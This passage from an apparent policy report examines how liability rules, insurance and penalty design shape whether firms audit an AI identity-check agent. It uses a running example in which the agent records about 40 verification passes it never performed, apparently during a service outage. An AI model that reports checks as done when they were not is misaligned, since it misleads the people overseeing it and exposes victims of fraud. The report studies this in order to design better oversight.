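People who send money to an impostor have a weaker claim against the impostor's bank. *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002) concerned a swindler whose Wachovia account had a name that suggested a link with the investment bank Bear Stearns. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that Wachovia owed no duty to a victim who was not its customer. On that reasoning, an American bank whose AI agent skipped the check on a swindler would be accountable to its regulator but not liable to a non-customer who lost money.

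Some states have dealt with age checks directly. Louisiana's law makes a pornography site that fails to check ages liable for damages resulting from a child's access, plus legal costs. Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Claims over harm by other users may also be barred by section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims about what their users post. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a boy who had told the dating app Grindr that he was an adult alleged that men he met through it had raped him when he was 15. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred his claims.

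### The EU Product Liability Directive

European countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and will apply to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

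The claimant must be an individual, and the damage must be one of three kinds:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes

Product liability does not cover pure financial loss. A person injured by a defective product can claim lost earnings, because those result from the injury, but someone who loses €5,000 to an impostor cannot claim the money, because the loss does not result from an injury or damaged property. The formation firm could not claim for its penalty either, because it is a company.

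A child diagnosed with a psychological illness after an agent failed to run a website's age check could have an arguable case against the agent's manufacturer. The child would need to show that the missing check was a defect and that the material they saw on the site caused the illness, which would be hard even with the Directive's presumptions. The website's operator would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had developed the agent, put its own name on it or substantially modified it.

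The Directive leaves financial losses to each country's existing law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Britain has kept its older law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that strict product liability there typically applies only where the AI is part of a physical product. A verification agent supplied over the internet would usually not be covered.

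### AI exclusions in insurance

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation, and a third applies to policies covering products and completed work.

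These exclusions may matter less to the formation firm than their publicity suggests, because general liability insurance mostly does not cover a stranger's purely financial loss. The firm would rely instead on its professional indemnity policy, which covers claims over faulty professional work, and its directors would rely on directors' and officers' insurance. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much wider "absolute" AI exclusion for both types of policy. It would remove cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, which would plainly include claims over the 40 false entries.

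British solicitors have some protection against such wordings. Their regulator sets minimum insurance terms, including cover of at least £3 million for an incorporated firm, and permits only certain exclusions. A formation agent outside a regulated profession has only the cover it could buy. If its policy does not mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for an AI agent's mistake as it would for a clerk's, although the two sides could dispute what they meant the policy to cover.

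Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A policy that covers deterioration would help a firm whose supplier had changed the model without telling it. It might not help the formation firm, whose agent may have been prone from its first day to inventing a pass during an outage.

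Under the Insurance Act 2015, a firm buying cover must also make a fair presentation of the risk to its insurer after a reasonable search for information. Suppose the formation firm told its insurer that a manager reviewed every identity check, when the manager was approving names in batches. If the insurer would have charged twice the premium had it known, it could halve what it pays on the claim. If it would have refused cover, it could pay nothing, but it would have to return the premium unless the firm had misled it deliberately or recklessly.

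## Do these rules make firms check the agent?

Under some liability rules, a firm that cares only about its own costs will choose not to look for its agent's missed checks, even if it bears most of the cost they cause. This is because an audit that finds missed checks also produces evidence that a supervisor can use against the firm.

### When it is cheaper not to look

A simple model shows how this can happen. A firm's expected penalty is the average amount it should expect to pay:

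*expected penalty = missed checks × chance of discovering each one × penalty for each one*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large firm's AI agent misses 1,000 identity checks a year. The supervisor has a 5% chance of discovering each missed check and imposes a £500 penalty for each one it discovers. The expected penalty is £25,000 a year.

An audit would cost £10,000 and reveal faults that the firm could repair, cutting the number of missed checks to 200. But the supervisor could also use the audit report to see where to look, which would raise the chance of discovery to 60%. The expected penalty would be £60,000, and the firm's total cost, including the audit, would be £70,000. The firm would therefore be £45,000 better off without the audit.

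A larger penalty would make this worse. On average, the supervisor would find 50 missed checks without the audit and 120 with it. At a penalty of £5,000 each, the firm would face £250,000 if it did not audit and £610,000 if it did, including the £10,000 cost of the audit. Yet the audit may well be worth having. If each missed check causes an average of £25 of harm to other people, the audit prevents £20,000 of harm for £10,000.

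A discount for self-reporting can change the firm's decision. Suppose the firm reports the 120 missed checks that the supervisor would otherwise find, and the supervisor reduces the penalty for each by 80%, to £100. The firm then pays £12,000 in penalties and £10,000 for the audit, which is £3,000 less than if it had not audited. With a 75% discount it would only break even. If it had to report all 200 missed checks, it would pay £30,000 in total, and not auditing would again be cheaper. The 30% discounts that Metro Bank and Starling received for settling would not help, because a firm that had never audited its agent could get the same discount.

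The model simplifies a good deal. It uses a fixed penalty for each missed check, which regulators rarely charge. It also omits that a bank may want to keep impostors out because they can cost it money. It therefore fits best where other people bear the harm, as they usually do with age checks and the companies register.

### Why monitoring can count against a firm

*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains that monitoring lowers a firm's expected liability by preventing misconduct, but raises it by making the firm more likely to be liable for any that remains. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in American law, which holds companies strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Kraakman adds that the argument also applies to civil claims over wrongs that are hard to detect.

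Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give an example similar to the one above in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If the firm doesn't monitor its employees, five break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of catching each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of catching each rises to one in two. The firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it will not monitor, however large the fine.

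Even when monitoring reduces a firm's liability, the firm may have too little incentive to monitor. If monitoring cut the number of offenders from five to two and raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in three, the firm's expected liability would fall from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. Preventing three offences would save it only a third of a fine. Legislators could increase the fine to compensate, but Arlen and Kraakman show that firms would then spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

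Employees may behave better because they fear being watched, but an AI agent has no such fear, so an audit reduces its missed checks only if the firm uses the results to repair the system. This removes one complication in the theory: under strict liability, a firm may be tempted to announce monitoring that it does not carry out, and its employees may guess that it is bluffing. A bluff would not improve an agent's performance, though it might still impress a supervisor.

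Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from "preventive measures", which stop wrongs without making the remaining ones easier to detect. Strict liability works well for prevention. Suppose the firm spends £10,000 on ordinary software that refuses to record a pass without a receipt from the document-reading service. If this cuts the missed checks to 200 and leaves the chance of discovery at 5%, the firm's total cost falls from £25,000 to £15,000. A firm under strict liability may therefore be willing to block future false entries but not want to find out how many it made last year.

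### Combining strict liability with a duty to monitor

One remedy is to hold a firm liable only if it failed to monitor properly. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a firm that faces an expected fine of twice the cost of monitoring will choose to monitor, because it then pays only for the monitoring. But a court has to decide how much monitoring is enough. A firm that monitors properly also pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it may do more of the risky business than it would if it had to pay for that harm.

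For most misconduct, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime, in which the firm is always liable but pays much less if it monitored, investigated and reported as it should have. They suggest setting each penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection, using the chance without monitoring for the full penalty and the chance with proper monitoring for the reduced one.

In the invented example, the full penalty would be £25 ÷ 0.05, or £500, and the reduced penalty would be £25 ÷ 0.6, or about £42. A firm that did not audit would expect to pay £25,000 in penalties, which equals the harm from its 1,000 missed checks. A firm that audited would expect to pay £5,000 for the harm from its 200 missed checks, plus £10,000 for the audit. In both cases the firm's expected costs match the costs to society, so the cheaper choice for the firm is also the better one for society.

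The discount also has to give a firm reason to report a missed check once it has found one. Reporting would cost £42, while staying silent would cost £500 if the supervisor found out anyway. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of being found out is above about 8%. A firm that was confident nobody would read its agent's logs might still say nothing.

Arlen opposes waiving the entire penalty. She told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2013 that firms would then have a reason to design pay schemes that encourage crime, then report the crime and keep the profits. A firm could similarly buy the cheapest AI agent available, report whatever the agent missed and keep the savings.

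British money-laundering law differs from this design. A firm that took all reasonable steps has a defence that removes the entire penalty, and a firm that fell short gets no fixed discount for reporting itself.

Another approach is to stop the authorities from using an audit against the firm that commissioned it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave environmental audits some protection of this kind. If this protection kept the chance of discovery at 5%, the audit in the example would reduce the firm's total cost to £15,000. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would report their own wrongdoing on a promise that officials will ignore what they learn. They also object that the authorities couldn't use a secret audit to pursue the individuals responsible.

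### Firms that cannot pay

These calculations assume that the firm can pay. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it has no more to lose. Such a party may take too little care, and may enter a business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. The problem is common. Arlen and Kraakman cite Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of American federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm.

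Suppose a small formation firm has £50,000 in assets and a 10% chance each year of causing £500,000 of losses for which it would be liable. It could buy a control for £4,000 that cuts the chance to 4%. A firm able to pay the whole £500,000 would save £30,000 a year on average, so it would buy the control. The small firm can lose only £50,000, so under strict liability it would save just £3,000 a year on average and would not buy the control, because that is less than the £4,000 price.

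Shavell shows that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. If a court would accept the £4,000 control as proper care, the small firm would buy it to remove its whole expected loss of £5,000. However, Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability can lead to greater care if care costs money. In this example, the negligence rule still works better even if the £4,000 comes out of the firm's assets, so which rule works better probably depends on the figures.

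Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance, minimum assets, liability for a parent company, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise it may make them less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. An insurer could fairly easily require a daily comparison of an agent's entries with the reading service's receipts, although some insurers are excluding AI risks instead. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), warns that requiring minimum assets or insurance can also keep some small firms out of a market they ought to be in.

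Penalties that destroy a firm can have a similar effect. Hamdani and Klement argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that a firm may monitor less if a single violation could ruin it however hard it tried to comply. Reducing violations from 40 to 5 does the firm little good if 5 are enough to close it. Losing Companies House authorisation could be such a penalty for a formation firm. The danger is smaller if Companies House follows its published criteria, which give credit for correcting mistakes quickly.

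Ofcom's fines have mostly gone unpaid, which suggests that a firm that can pay but refuses to is just as hard to deter with fines. A discount for reporting is worth little to a firm that does not expect to pay the full penalty.

Arlen and Kraakman suggest that, where firms may be unable to pay, authorities might inspect their monitoring from time to time and penalise poor monitoring before any other wrong comes to light. FINRA did much the same when it fined Banyan Securities for failing to commission a test of its controls. A small firm can pay a modest fine of this kind.

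### How firms could game each rule

Whether an audit is worth its cost to the firm depends on the rule. The figures below come from the invented example and assume that the audit is enough to satisfy a reasonable-steps defence. They also assume that, with an independent log, the supervisor has a 60% chance of discovering each missed check, whether or not the firm audits.

| Rule | Firm's cost without the audit | Firm's cost with the audit | How someone could game it |
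|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £25,000 | £70,000 | Avoid creating records of missed checks |
| Strict liability with an 80% discount for reporting | £25,000 | £22,000 | Report only what the supervisor would have found |
| Reasonable-steps defence | £25,000 | £10,000 | Buy controls that look good on paper |
| Personal liability for a manager | £25,000 | £70,000 | Give a junior employee the responsibility, or make sure the manager knows little |
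| Independent log open to the supervisor | £300,000 | £70,000 | Generate receipts for checks that test very little |

An independent log changes the firm's decision because the supervisor can discover missed checks even if the firm never looks for them. Since ignorance no longer protects the firm, it has a strong reason to find and repair the fault first, even without a discount. The reading service already creates suitable records, so the main change would be to give supervisors routine access to them.

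Firms could still abuse such a log. An agent or a hurried employee could send the reading service the same passport 40 times to produce 40 receipts, and a firm could choose a service known for passing nearly everyone. Mandatory testing has a similar weakness, because a firm can test the agent only when every tool is working, or test one version and then use another. Shavell notes that how well safety regulation works depends on how well the regulator can design it. A rule that named a particular test could soon be out of date.

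Personal liability can change who makes the decision, though it does not change the firm's costs and benefits. Kraakman reports Polinsky and Shavell's argument that a firm often cannot punish its employees severely enough to make them careful, since the worst it can usually do is dismiss them. Polinsky and Shavell would hold the firm strictly liable and the employee liable only for negligence. A director who risks prosecution may insist on an audit that the firm's accountant would reject. But an anxious manager may demand excessive precautions, or avoid learning anything that could later count as knowledge.

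Personal liability is also a poor substitute for the firm's own. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, introduces Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser's model for balancing the two and notes that rules limiting liability to the board or senior management can shield a company and its shareholders. The traditional English rule in *Tesco* had largely this effect for offences requiring a guilty mind.

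### Cosmetic compliance

Critics of reasonable-steps defences usually argue that firms will adopt measures that only look careful. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) examined the many American laws that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. She found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many may serve largely as window-dressing. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and a court will struggle to tell the difference after something has gone wrong.

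Krawiec describes two problems. Companies that profit from misconduct can continue it while paying less for it, and honest companies have to buy expensive programmes they may not need, because a court might treat the absence of one as a fault. She also argues that the standard may drift, because a word like "effective" is open to interpretation and the companies, lawyers and compliance consultants who interpret it have the most to gain from a convenient answer. She does not think that all compliance programmes are useless, or that most managers are insincere.

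If the formation firm's manager had signed off all 1,000 clients one by one in a day, the signatures would have been a clear example of such window-dressing.

Arlen agrees that effective compliance programmes are "all too easy to fake", as she told Corporate Crime Reporter, so she opposes a defence based on a programme alone. She would give credit for reporting wrongdoing and co-operating with the authorities. This is a strong reply to Krawiec, because a supervisor can easily tell whether a firm reported 40 missed checks but may have to guess whether it takes compliance seriously.

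Arlen and Kraakman also argue that even a badly defined duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. They think courts can judge some precautions fairly well after the event. For example, a court can listen to a broker's recorded telephone calls, but will find it harder to assess how carefully the broker was supervised. Controls on an AI agent can be among the precautions that are easier to judge. A court can find out whether the software blocked entries without receipts, and an expert can switch off a copy of the reading service to see what happens. Krawiec's criticism applies more strongly to staff training, policy documents and sign-offs.

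Yockey (2012) says that American enforcement against foreign bribery encourages static compliance programmes that cannot deal with a changing risk. A firm could have the same problem if it tested its agent in January and still relied on the certificate in June, after two changes of model. Yockey recommends regulation based on collaboration and experiment. Krawiec doubts that this approach suits compliance programmes, because it gives companies more influence over the standards they have to meet.

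### Evidence that penalties and credit change conduct

Researchers find it hard to measure whether penalties deter misconduct, because they mostly see only detected misconduct. Arlen pointed out in her interview that a rise in convictions may mean more crime or more interest in prosecuting it. The best evidence comes from pollution, where inspectors can measure what leaves a factory.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that an additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, which suggests that other mills noticed. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But these mills had to measure and report their own discharges regularly, so the regulator did not depend on an optional audit. In that respect, they were more like a firm with an independent log than one whose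 missed checks leave no trace.

The evidence on credit for self-reporting is more mixed. Toffel and Short (2011) found that American facilities that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations later improved their compliance, and that regulators inspected them less. But firms that choose to report may already be more conscientious, so the discount may not have caused all of the improvement. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. This supports Krawiec's doubts about giving credit for a promise, but also suggests outside inspection can make the promise more reliable.

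In the most relevant experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how industrial plants' pollution was audited. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

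None of these studies involved AI or identity checks. The Indian result is still directly relevant to a firm that relies on its supplier, or on a reading service that wants to keep the firm's business, to report how often the agent fails. An independent log may be much less independent if the firm chooses and pays whoever keeps it.

### Formal models of delegation and checking

Even if a firm wants someone to check the agent, the person doing it may have different priorities. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who chooses how much work to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check the results. If the worker finds an error, they do the task again themselves. The chance of success is:

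*(1 − d)p<sub>w</sub> + dp<sub>a</sub> + d(1 − p<sub>a</sub>)φ(s)p<sub>w</sub>*

Here *d* is the probability that the worker delegates the task, *p<sub>w</sub>* and *p<sub>a</sub>* are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and *φ(s)* is the chance that checking effort *s* reveals an error. The three terms cover tasks the worker does directly, tasks the AI gets right, and errors the worker catches and corrects. Under the model's assumptions, extra checking finds fewer and fewer errors and becomes increasingly burdensome. The worker weighs the rewards of success against the consequences of failure and their own effort, and the employer may value all of these differently.

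Under these assumptions, a worker will usually delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in circumstances can make them switch. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. With those rates, a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors will do every task by hand if that takes 1.3 units of effort per task, but will delegate every task unchecked if it takes 1.5. The success rate then drops by ten percentage points, which leaves the employer worse off even though the worker has made a sensible choice. A worker who is good at spotting errors (a score of 1 on the paper's scale) would also delegate everything at an effort of 1.5, but would check the results and raise the success rate to about 81%.

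A more accurate AI system can make checking less worthwhile, because the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. The formation firm's agent checked about 96% of clients properly. If an AI's success rate rose from 65% to 96%, a worker would have to be almost nine times better at spotting errors before any checking was worth the effort. Huang and colleagues also find that changing workers' incentives does not always help the employer. A firm might do better to make checking easier, for example by showing the manager the reading service's reply next to each entry.

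The model describes a single task and, in its main version, a worker who knows how accurate the AI is. A real manager may not know that, and may also worry about being blamed. But the model shows that even a manager who is neither lazy nor biased can rationally approve a batch unread if the firm rewards the manager for finishing the queue and almost never discovers an error.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) considers how a supplier could convince customers that its human oversight is real. The supplier might promise to pay several times the customer's loss if the oversight fails, since a supplier with no real oversight could not afford that promise. English courts will enforce such a clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, courts recognise that interest only if the market already uses these promises, and the market uses them only if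 it expects courts to enforce them. The market can therefore settle into using strong promises or none, and a long enough loss of insurance can make it abandon them. Restoring the insurance does not necessarily bring the promises back.

Software has checked the core of the proof, but that does not show that courts behave as the model assumes. Bauer says that he knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and that he calibrated the main figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from data. He discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a practitioner book based on this line of research.

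### Which rule would have caught the 40 files

Under strict liability, the timing of the formation firm's check matters a lot. If the firm had compared the agent's entries with the reading service's receipts before the manager approved the batch, it would have found 40 gaps but no breaches, because it had not yet taken on the clients or sent anything to Companies House. The same comparison a day later would have found evidence of 40 breaches.

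Strict liability therefore gave the firm a reason to check early, but not necessarily a strong one. At £500 per missed check and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty for the 40 missed checks is £1,000. A firm that expected one such outage and considered only penalties would not pay £2,000 for software to prevent it. After filing the statements, the firm would have had even less reason to look, because a review that raised the chance of discovery to 60% would raise the expected penalty to £12,000.

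The defence of having taken all reasonable steps is more promising, since a firm that had not taken such an obvious precaution would struggle to use it. But the firm would have had to realise this in advance, and it might have believed that a manager's approval was enough. Making the manager personally liable would probably not have helped, because the batch screen showed only the word "verified". Making the director who chose that screen liable might have led to a better one.

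The most reliable rule would have required Companies House to refuse any technology-based statement without a confirmed receipt number. The firm would have discovered the outage that day, whatever it thought about the chance of a penalty. The rule would also protect the firm's money-laundering checks, but only if the firm matched the receipts before taking the clients on.

The rule would not catch a fault like Stash Capital's, where genuine receipts could have hidden incomplete checks. A firm has to test the service to find such a fault, and the test may uncover years of old breaches. A large discount for reporting would matter most in such cases, because without one the firm may be better off not testing.
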